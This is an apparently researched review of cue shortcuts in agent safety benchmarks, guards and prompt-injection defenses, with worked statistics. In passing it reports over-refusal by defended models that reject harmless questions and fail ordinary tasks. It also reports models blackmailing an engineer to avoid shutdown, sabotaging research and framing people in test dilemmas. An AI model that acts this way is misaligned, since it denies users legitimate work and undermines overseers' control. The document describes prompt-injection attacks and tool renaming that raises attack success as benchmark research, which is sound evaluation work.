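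Li and colleagues do not report the trained model's safe/unsafe accuracy on ATBench, which readers could use to compare its gains on familiar and unfamiliar data. Training a copy of the model on the same trajectories with shuffled verdicts would show how much of the gain comes from learning the task format. Another copy could be trained on 2,000 trajectories from a different team's generator. Partial-input baselines that receive only the agent's last reply or only the tool names would show which cues the training data contains. The most convincing test would use logs from deployed agents, labeled by people who had no part in designing the generator.

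### Two guards on unfamiliar data

The guard from *AgentDoG*, whose team overlaps with ATBench's, scored 91.8% on R-Judge but 64.0% on the larger ATBench. If it had relied mainly on the quirks of its laboratory's generator, one would expect the opposite order. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out what kinds of error it made:

| Model | First ATBench: unsafe caught | Safe flagged | Larger ATBench: unsafe caught | Safe flagged |
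|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before guard training | 53% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| The same model after it | 96% | 10% | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 18% | 79% | 41% |

The guard still caught most of the unsafe records in the larger release, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 61%. GPT-5.2 also raised many more false alarms, so the new safe records probably look more dangerous than the old ones. On the larger ATBench, training mainly made the model call more records unsafe. It flagged 75% of all records after training, up from 10% before, while its balanced accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%.

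A guard that flags any trace of an attack would produce this pattern. One could test this explanation by comparing the guard's false alarms on safe records that contain no attack with its false alarms on safe records where the agent resists an attack.

For *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) extracted threats from 110 papers, turned them into a pool of 7,308 risky tasks, and ran these with OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer. They labelled each run only after it ended, so the agent had no assigned label to act out. Cues could still arise, because the data includes runs in which the agent refused, failed or stopped, and an early ending might predict the label "safe".

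On the first release of ATBench, one of the BraveGuard models scored 86.4%, below two of the AgentDoG guards at 87.4% and 87.6%. The *BraveGuard* paper attributes the AgentDoG guards' lead mainly to format, because ATBench's records have the same layout as AgentDoG's training data. This is plausible, but the gap is at most 1.2 points, or six records, and may be due to chance.

The order reverses on AgentHazard, whose tasks the BraveGuard team ran with OpenClaw, the agent that also produced their training data. With GPT-5.5 as the model inside OpenClaw, the three BraveGuard models averaged 82.4% accuracy and the two AgentDoG guards 64.6%. Most of this lead comes from the mix of labels. The reported figures are consistent with a test of 263 runs, 195 of them unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would score 74.1%. The BraveGuard models flag more of both the safe and the unsafe runs, and their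 lead in balanced accuracy is only about five points, 74% to 69%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro inside OpenClaw, 244 of the 263 runs were unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would score 92.8%, higher than the BraveGuard average of 89.7%.

Each family of guards did better on records in its own format, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, agents and label mix. Converting the same runs into both formats and testing both families on each version would show how much the format matters.

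## How well do simple cues predict the answers in agent safety benchmarks?

The records printed in the ATBench paper are only weak evidence of cues. For several other agent safety benchmarks, researchers have measured how well rules too simple to judge safety can score. Some of these rules beat most of the guards tested on the same data. It is less clear whether guards use the same cues, because few experiments have tested this and the results vary by guard.

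### Three levels of evidence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat each record as a pair $x = (s, z)$, where $z$ is the suspected cue, such as a tool's name, and $s$ is everything else that matters for judging the action. The recorded label is $y$, and $g(x)$ is the guard's decision (1 to block, 0 to allow). Their audit requires three kinds of evidence, each harder to obtain than the one before.

At the first level, the cue predicts the label. The auditor builds a rule $r$ that receives only the cue and scores it with a metric $\mathcal{M}$ such as F1:

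$$S_{\text{pred}}(r) = \mathcal{M}\big(\{(r(z_i),\, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)$$

A hypothesis-only baseline is a test of this kind.

At the second level, the guard's decisions correlate with the cue. Within a group of comparable records, such as all the safe ones, the auditor compares how often the guard blocks records with the cue and records without it:

$$\Delta_{\text{assoc}} = \Pr[g(x)=1 \mid \text{cue present}] - \Pr[g(x)=1 \mid \text{cue absent}]$$

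If a guard blocks 30% of the safe requests that contain "urgent" and 5% of those that don't, the difference is 25 percentage points. But urgent requests may also involve more money, and the guard may be responding to the amount.

At the third level, changing only the cue changes the decision. The auditor applies an edit $T$ to each of $n$ records and counts how often the guard's decision flips:

$$p_{\text{flip}}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i) \neq g(T(x_i))\big]$$

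Some guards give different answers to the same input, so some decisions would flip without any edit. For these guards, the auditor repeats each call and compares the probability of blocking before and after:

$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\Pr[g(T(x_i))=1] - \Pr[g(x_i)=1]\Big\}$$

Unlike the edits in a contrast set, these edits should leave the correct answer unchanged. If an edit gives a good reason to judge the action safer or more dangerous, a changed decision is not evidence of a shortcut.

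### A tag, a verb and the name of a tool

The audit used data from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which collected runs of agents on older benchmarks and labelled each tool call safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict scoring counts controversial calls as unsafe. One of its datasets has 1,220 steps from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while attackers' instructions appear in some of the tool outputs. *StepGuard* (August 2026) still uses this dataset.

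AgentDojo's attack templates put the attacker's text between tags containing the word INFORMATION. These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps, but also of 321 of the 868 safe steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore used a rule that labels a step unsafe if the tags appear in its history and the current tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs for actions with side effects, including "send", "delete" and "update".

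This rule catches 342 of the 352 unsafe steps. Its F1 is .802 and its balanced accuracy is .894. Of the eight guards that Mou and colleagues tested on these steps, only their own TS-Guard had a higher F1 (.862). GPT-4o, a general-purpose model they used as a guard, had an F1 of .566.

The comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose the verbs after looking at the data. The rule is partly sensible, since an agent that has just read an attacker's text and is about to send or delete something may well be doing what the attacker wants. But the tag is artificial, because real attackers have no reason to use it.

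Their lookup by tool name depends even more on the dataset. Its F1 fell from .901 to .495 when the test domain, such as banking or travel, was missing from training. Much of this drop occurred because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain. For the rest, the lookup defaulted to "safe", the most common label overall.

| Held-out steps | Number | Share unsafe | Lookup: F1 | Lookup: balanced accuracy | "Always unsafe": F1 |
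|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool appears in another domain | 211 | 67.8% | .797 | .508 | .808 |
| Tool appears in no other domain | 1,009 | 20.7% | .000 | .500 | .343 |
| All | 1,220 | 28.9% | .495 | .658 | .448 |

Even on steps with familiar tools, the lookup's balanced accuracy was no better than chance. It labelled nearly all of those steps unsafe, including 64 of the 68 safe ones. The pooled balanced accuracy of .658 is higher only because steps with familiar tools are unsafe more often than the others. The pneumonia detector's pooled score was too high for a similar reason, since the detector could distinguish two hospitals with different rates of disease.

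The fall to .495 therefore shows that memorised tool names are useless in a new domain. Finding out how well a guard that reads the tool's description would do there requires testing real guards on held-out data.

Benchmark makers can also make the tool's name less informative. In the test set from *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), every call that breaks the rules uses a permitted tool. For example, an agent might use the transfer tool to send more than the limit. A guard cannot find these violations by looking for forbidden tools, but it could still predict the label from the tool's name if some tools appear mostly in violations.

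### What "always unsafe" scores

The last column of the table follows from a short formula. Let $p$ be the share of unsafe items in a test set. A guard that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A classifier that labels every item unsafe has an F1 score on the unsafe class of .18 when a tenth of the items are unsafe, .67 when half are, and .95 when nine tenths are. Its balanced accuracy is .50 in all three cases.

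Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this formula to R-Judge, which uses F1 as its main metric. In the version they used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the constant policy scores .690. Of the 21 models from 2024 and 2025 that they tested, five scored lower, between .30 and .57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records correctly but missed many unsafe ones. Its F1 was .702, .012 above the constant policy, while its balanced accuracy was .76.

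The same calculation gives similar results for the datasets from Mou and colleagues. One comes from ASB (Agent Security Bench), which gives agents access to malicious tools, and another from AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks.

| Test set | Share unsafe | F1 of "always unsafe" | Systems with a lower F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo steps | 28.9% | .448 | 2 of 8 guards |
| ASB steps | 48.4% | .653 | 7 of 8 guards |
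| R-Judge | 52.7% | .690 | 5 of 21 models |
| AgentHarm steps | 71.8% | .836 | 4 of 8 guards |

On the ASB steps, only TS-Guard, with an F1 of .948, beat the constant policy, and it had trained on steps from other parts of ASB. Wang, Han and colleagues point out that it was already known that a constant policy can get a high F1. An F1 score can still be informative if the constant policy's score is reported beside it.

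F1 also depends on what counts as one item. In the AgentHarm data, the 72 harmful interactions have 7.29 steps on average and the 125 benign ones have 1.65. If each step counts once, long harmful interactions dominate the score. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated TS-Guard's results with each interaction counting equally:

| | Each step counts once | Each interaction counts equally |
|---|---|---|
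| Share unsafe | 71.8% | 36.5% |
| TS-Guard, F1 | .902 | .719 |
| "Always unsafe", F1 | .836 | .535 |
| TS-Guard, balanced accuracy | .754 | .776 |

TS-Guard's F1 fell from .902 to .719 almost entirely because the mix of safe and unsafe items changed. If it had caught the same share of unsafe items and wrongly flagged the same share of safe ones, the new mix alone would have lowered its F1 to about .70. Its lead over the constant policy grew from .066 to .184. Counting steps suits a company that wants to know how many tool calls a guard will judge correctly, while counting interactions suits one that cares about whole tasks.

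In the AgentHarm data, every step from the harmful source files is labeled unsafe and every step from the benign ones is labeled safe. If these files correspond to harmful and benign requests, as their names suggest, a guard could get every label right by judging the user's request and ignoring the tool call.

### Editing the cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger first compared how often seven guards blocked safe steps that contained the tag from AgentDojo's attacks and safe steps that didn't, to find out whether guards respond to the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The gap was 10.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and between 3 and 6 points for the other five guards. This is only a correlation, because steps with the tag also contain an attacker's text.

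They then chose 64 steps with the tag, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of AgentDojo's four domains, and made edited copies. One edit changed the tag's wording from INFORMATION to UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT. Another replaced each tool's name with a meaningless string but kept its description. A placebo edit changed only the file's spacing. They sent every version to each of the two models three times, in a mixed order, so that random variation and drift over time would not look like an effect of the edits.

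| Edit | Haiku 4.5: change in blocking (95% range) | GPT-5.6 Luna: change in blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.3 points (−15.1 to −2.5) | 0.0 points |
| Tool names replaced | +11.5 points (2.7 to 20.6) | +1.0 point |
| Placebo | −1.6 points (−6.8 to 2.8) | +1.0 point |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarm rate changed. It blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the new tag and 76% with meaningless tool names. Its accuracy was 73.4% on the originals, 81.8% with the new tag and 62.0% with the meaningless names. The choice of names in a benchmark can therefore change this guard's score by almost 20 points, while Luna's score would hardly change.

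This evidence does not establish that Haiku relies on a shortcut. The new tag states more clearly that the text is untrusted, which is relevant to safety, and a guard has some reason to be suspicious of a tool with a meaningless name. No independent reviewers checked whether the edits left the correct answers unchanged. The new wording changed Haiku's blocking rate on only six of the 64 steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger picked Haiku because it had the largest correlation with the tag, so its result does not show how common such sensitivity is.

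The experiment shows that a correlation can overstate the effect of a tag's wording. Luna blocked safe steps 10.5 percentage points more often when they had the tag, but rewording the tag made no difference on average. Haiku blocked safe steps 74 points more often when they had the tag, but rewording it changed how often Haiku blocked them by about 17 points. Much of the gap probably comes from the attacker's text, which the rewording left in place, or from the presence of any tag at all.

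Another comparison suggests that guards do use context. In the AgentHarm data, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, was safe in one context and unsafe in another. TS-Guard gave the unsafe steps an average risk score of .922 and the safe ones .413. The safe steps did not score higher on average in any of the groups. A guard that used only the tool call could not have told the safe and unsafe steps apart, although TS-Guard may have been responding to the wording of the request.

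### New names for the same attack

Tool names can also change what agents do. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three benchmarks but kept the attacker's goal and the scoring rules the same. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

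ASB gives many of its malicious tools alarming names, such as "DNSPoisoning", so researchers replaced these names with neutral ones. MCPTox, which hides malicious instructions in tool descriptions, mostly uses neutral names, so they replaced those with alarming ones.

| Change | Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Attack success, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ASB: alarming names made neutral | 36.7% → 48.3% | 20.9% → 34.1% |
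| MCPTox: neutral names made alarming | 32.0% → 21.0% | 9.0% → 4.9% |

The alarming names in MCPTox were also longer than the originals and had a different format, so alarming words may not be the only reason attacks succeeded less often. When Karamchandani and colleagues used harmless names of the same length and format as the alarming ones, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate still fell by 8.5 points, compared with 11 for the alarming names. Most of the effect on GPT-5-mini therefore did not require alarming words. The harmless names hardly changed Haiku 4.5's attack success rate, so the words may matter more for that model, but its rate was too low to begin with for a firm conclusion.

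They could not run the same control on ASB because, as is often the case, it was difficult to edit the cue without changing anything else. They found suitable new names for 30 tools, but in a blind check only 10 of these names still described what the tool did.

AgentDojo has no malicious tools, so ordinary tools that the attacks needed were given alarming names. Renaming them changed the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini by only half a percentage point, but the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks that needed the renamed tools fell by 5.4 points.

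### Surface rules in defenses against prompt injection

AgentDojo and MCPTox both test prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads. Two well-known defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model on examples of harmless and attacked prompts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such training biases the model against text late in the prompt, words common in attacks, or unfamiliar topics.

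The evidence is strongest for position. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model and question | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, first question | 0.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3, second question | 4.0% | 90.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, first question | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
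| Mistral, second question | 2.3% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Attack text in the training data often comes late in the prompt, so a model can reduce its training error by learning to treat whatever comes last as an attack. But a defended model is supposed to ignore instructions planted by outsiders, so refusing the last of two questions is a mistake only if the prompt contained enough information to show that both came from the user.

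To test for trigger words, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. LakeraGuard, a separate guard that screens prompts, wrongly rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. When the researchers deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7%, so the words account for about 11 points of the 49-point increase. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute increases of this size to the trigger words, but the two sets contain different prompts. Deleting the words had a larger effect on another guard, ProtectAIv2, whose rejections fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

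The effect was smaller for models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. On the prompts with trigger words, three of the four defended models refused 5 to 12 percentage points more often than their undefended versions, and the fourth refused slightly less often.

The evidence for a bias against unfamiliar topics is weak. Average accuracy on MMLU and two harder exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But these results were not compared with results on familiar topics, and three of the four averages for defended models are within about 0.1 points of the accuracies from the two-question test, so the position effect may explain much of the drop. The defenses still lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points when an MMLU question came first in the prompt, so some of the drop has another cause, which could be unfamiliar topics or the extra training.

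In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that models' refusals on popular sets of harmful requests depend heavily on overtly alarming language. They also found that more than 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, are nearly identical to another request in it, so a model's score partly reflects how often the same request appears.

### Safe because nothing happens

An acting agent can also follow a constant policy by refusing every task or doing nothing. Its attack success rate will be zero because it never carries out instructions from either attackers or users.

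In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts doing nothing as the right answer. τ-bench isn't a safety benchmark, but many safety benchmarks also reward an agent for not doing what it was asked.

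AgentDojo reports the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with and without attacks, alongside the attack success rate, so readers can tell an agent that resists attacks from one that does nothing. InjecAgent has no measure of legitimate task completion, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, so a good score could come from either. Reporting both numbers is still uncommon. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attack success was the most common metric in the research it covered, but only 19 papers also measured usefulness under the same attack.

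When researchers report both attack success and task completion, some defenses perform much like the do-nothing agent. In *CT0* (2026), a guard that searches for fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks on AgentDojo, 16 of which had succeeded without it. But the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, down from 42. This trade-off isn't inevitable. Another guard in the same paper let through two attacks, and when there were no attacks, the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks with it, down from 23.

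The loss can be almost total on *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* argues that earlier benchmarks reward an agent for ignoring every instruction in outside text, because nearly all of those instructions are attacks. Real web pages also contain useful ones, such as "please log in first". Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defense that fixes the plan in advance lowers performance only slightly. Every task in AgentDyn requires such changes and includes at least one helpful outside instruction.

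Defenses that look about equally good by attack success rate can differ widely in how many tasks agents still complete. *Kairos* (2026) compares several defenses on AgentDyn. Without a defense, agents completed 55.5% of the tasks under attack, and 37.8% of the attacks succeeded. An injection detector and Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, both reduced attack success to a few percent, but agents completed only 0.6% of the tasks with the detector and 5.8% with Progent. With Kairos, the paper's own defense, 1.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 37.1% of the tasks.

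Training a model to resist injections can also leave it unable to do many of its tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave AgentDojo's 97 tasks to models trained with StruQ or SecAlign and to undefended models. The defended models failed to produce a valid first action on 47–77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for the undefended ones. The models had not yet read any outside text at that point, so no attack could have caused these failures. Mistral completed 50.5% of the tasks without a defense, but with SecAlign it completed 1% and ran out of steps on the rest.

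That is the most extreme case they found. Llama 3 with StruQ also failed at the first step on 77% of the tasks, but it usually recovered and completed 80.4% overall, compared with 86.6% for ordinary Llama 3. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign built on Llama 3.1, completed 85.6%. Defense training therefore doesn't always make an agent useless, but we can't tell from an attack success rate whether it has.

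In the position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose separately scoring whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within the authority the user gave it, and whether it resisted the attacker. An agent that does nothing fails the first test and passes the other two. They also argue that training cannot make a model's actions safe, because the text it reads does not specify how much authority the user granted. This is too strong as a general claim, since a request to pay one particular bill conveys a good deal about what the agent may do, even if it leaves some limits unstated.

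Some 2026 benchmarks distinguish doing a task safely from not doing it. *BARC-Bench* (2026) sorts each attempt into safe completion, deferral to the user and unsafe action. However, its main safety score is the share of tasks on which an agent commits no violation in five attempts, so an agent that always deferred would score 100%. *AURA-Eval* (2026) pairs its scenarios. The agent can do what the user asks without causing harm in the first scenario of each pair but not in the second, so an agent that always refuses handles only the second correctly.

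## What happens to agent safety results when a whole source of data is held out?

The lookup by tool name failed when a whole task area was held out, because it had no other information to use when a name was new. A detector that reads the whole text might do better. Researchers have run similar tests on trained detectors, guards and agents. Some of these systems did much worse on data from a new source, while others kept most of their gains.

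### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign ones include general questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

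As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Fomin's detector is a linear classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Fomin tested it in two ways. Cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and tests on each fifth after training on the rest, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. The leave-one-dataset-out test holds out each dataset in turn. These are the AUCs for detectors built on four language models:

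| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .996 | .912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .999 | .920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | .998 | .845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | .998 | .829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. With an AUC of .996, the detector ranks a random malicious prompt below a random benign one 0.4% of the time. With an AUC of .912, it does so 8.8% of the time, or 22 times as often.

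Some of this gap may arise because the classifiers' scores are not comparable. In the second test, each dataset is scored by a different classifier, and Fomin pools all the scores to calculate one AUC. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A developer with a new kind of data would also have trouble choosing a threshold, but that is a different problem from failing to recognise attacks.

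Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison for each one. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Dataset also in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

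Holding out a whole source of data lowers results by about 1 to 25 points, and the size of the drop is hard to predict from the kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was held out, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

The results for InjecAgent, which hides attackers' instructions in tool outputs, matter most for agents and are the hardest to interpret. When InjecAgent was held out, the detector built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. These scores don't measure whether a detector can tell a poisoned tool output from a clean one, because InjecAgent has no benign examples. It also seems to be the only one of the 18 datasets with tool calls, so a detector could catch every attack by treating any unfamiliar format as malicious, or miss every attack by treating it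 as benign.

A detector can perform much worse on new datasets and still be useful. Fomin set the held-out detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 3.0% of benign prompts, the same rate as LlamaGuard. At that threshold, it caught 60.4% of the indirect prompt injections, while LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. LlamaGuard did much better on plainly harmful requests, which it was built to catch. It caught 97.4% of them, while the held-out detector caught 63.9%.

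### Why the detectors did worse

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. After merging two nearly identical datasets, Fomin had six that were entirely malicious, five that were entirely benign and six that were mixed. Recognising any of the eleven single-label datasets is enough to predict the label, much as recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia detector.

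Suppose a rule recognises each prompt's dataset and scores the prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts. Based on the published dataset sizes and label shares, its AUC on the whole collection would be about .97, even though it can't distinguish any two prompts from the same dataset. A detector could therefore get most of the way from .5 to .996 without using any information about attacks.

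The one-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap between the two tests averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets. (Fomin left out the sixth, which is 95% malicious. With it, the average is 41.1.) One of the five, WildJailbreak, is also mostly malicious, but Jayavibhav is half malicious and half benign, so recognising it reveals almost nothing about the label. Accuracy on Jayavibhav was still 25 points lower when that dataset was held out. The detector must have lost something else, perhaps exposure to the typical wording of the dataset's attacks or to its makers' idea of what counts as an attack.

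To look for shortcuts inside the detector, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a detector trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.25. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met that definition. The count would be 7 with a threshold of 0.3 and 28 with a threshold of 0.7. I think "shortcut" is too strong a word for some of these features, because one that really detects password theft will also lose its weight when the only dataset containing password theft is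 missing.

Deleting all 14 features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from .867 to .866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard fixes didn't close it either:

| Change to training | Effect on held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Make features look alike across datasets (DANN) | +0.4 |
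| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | about 0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

As in DomainBed, no fix beat ordinary training by a full point. Fomin didn't tune the fixes exhaustively and says better settings for DANN may exist.

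Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the result in the second row implies that the directions that identify a dataset also carry some information about attacks. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, so a developer who erases traces of the source may also erase information the detector needs.

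### Is safe behaviour harder to carry over than skill?

Unlike a detector, which only labels text, an agent has to choose what to do. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) start from reports that agents often remain capable on new tasks but stop being safe. They argue that this is partly inherent, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the quickest way does.

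For example, if nothing lies between a drone and its target, moving the target by a metre changes the best route slightly. If a forbidden zone lies between them, the same move can switch the best route from the right of the zone to the left. A learner that has seen routes to nearby targets can guess the first change much more easily than the second.

The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between the change in the solution and the change in the task. For a mapping $K$ from tasks $Q$ to controllers,

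$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert}$$

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result about machines whose next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. The task specifies how costly each kind of deviation from the desired state is. An ordinary controller minimises the expected cost, while a safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. In words, the theorem states that under three technical conditions, the safe controller's sensitivity to the task is at least a certain multiple of the ordinary controller's, and that this multiple can be as large as you like. The multiple is

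$$c = \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}$$

Here $A$ describes how the current state carries over to the next step, $B$ describes how actions affect the state, and $R$ sets the penalty on actions. The number $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of the three align.

If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ all equal 1, the multiple is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$, and the theorem's conditions require $\lVert A\rVert$ to be below about 0.26. When $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.02, the safe controller is at least 8 times as sensitive. At 0.25 the multiple is 0.67, which doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. The theorem therefore gives its strongest guarantee for machines that settle down almost immediately by themselves, which are not the ones people worry about most. But in simulations, Slutzky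 and colleagues consistently found the safe controller more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

The theorem also concerns sensitivity, not learning. Slutzky and colleagues took the link between the two from earlier work and tested it by training agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table gives the imitation error, which measures how far the agent's outputs are from its teacher's on the same inputs. These errors can't be compared across settings.

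| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear machine | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-relations software | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The last setting is the only one with a language model. An agent built on a Llama model with about a billion parameters operated a simulated web browser, doing jobs such as creating a customer account from a name and an email address. It was trained to imitate GPT-5.2, which served as two different teachers. The safe teacher's prompt included requirements such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about an invalid email address. The agent imitated both teachers about equally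 well on the training tasks. On new kinds of task, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other.

This fits the theory, but the error doesn't count unsafe actions, since an agent could differ from its teacher by either rewording a warning or leaving it out. The safety requirements were in the teacher's prompt but apparently not in the agent's, so the agent had to infer the rules from examples. A larger agent that can read the rules might lose much less. Slutzky and colleagues also point out that they studied only imitation, and that agents can learn safety in other ways, such as acting and getting feedback.

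### Training on the test's scenarios or on the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, compared several kinds of safety training meant to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The researchers measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

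| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers told Claude to think about its values while it wrote the replies, then deleted this instruction before training on the replies. In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helps the user think through the choice. The AI has no tools and does not face the choice itself, so this data looks much less like the test.

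Kutasov and colleagues then used an automated assessment that covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the three test scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The advice and the larger set of similar scenarios would have seemed equally good to someone who looked only at the three test scenarios.

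The advice worked because of its quality as well as because it covered situations unlike those in the test. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The broader assessment is better evidence than the three scenarios because the researchers used the scenarios to compare many versions of their data. This is again the problem of using test results to choose a model. The scenarios were new to the model, though, since Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing them.

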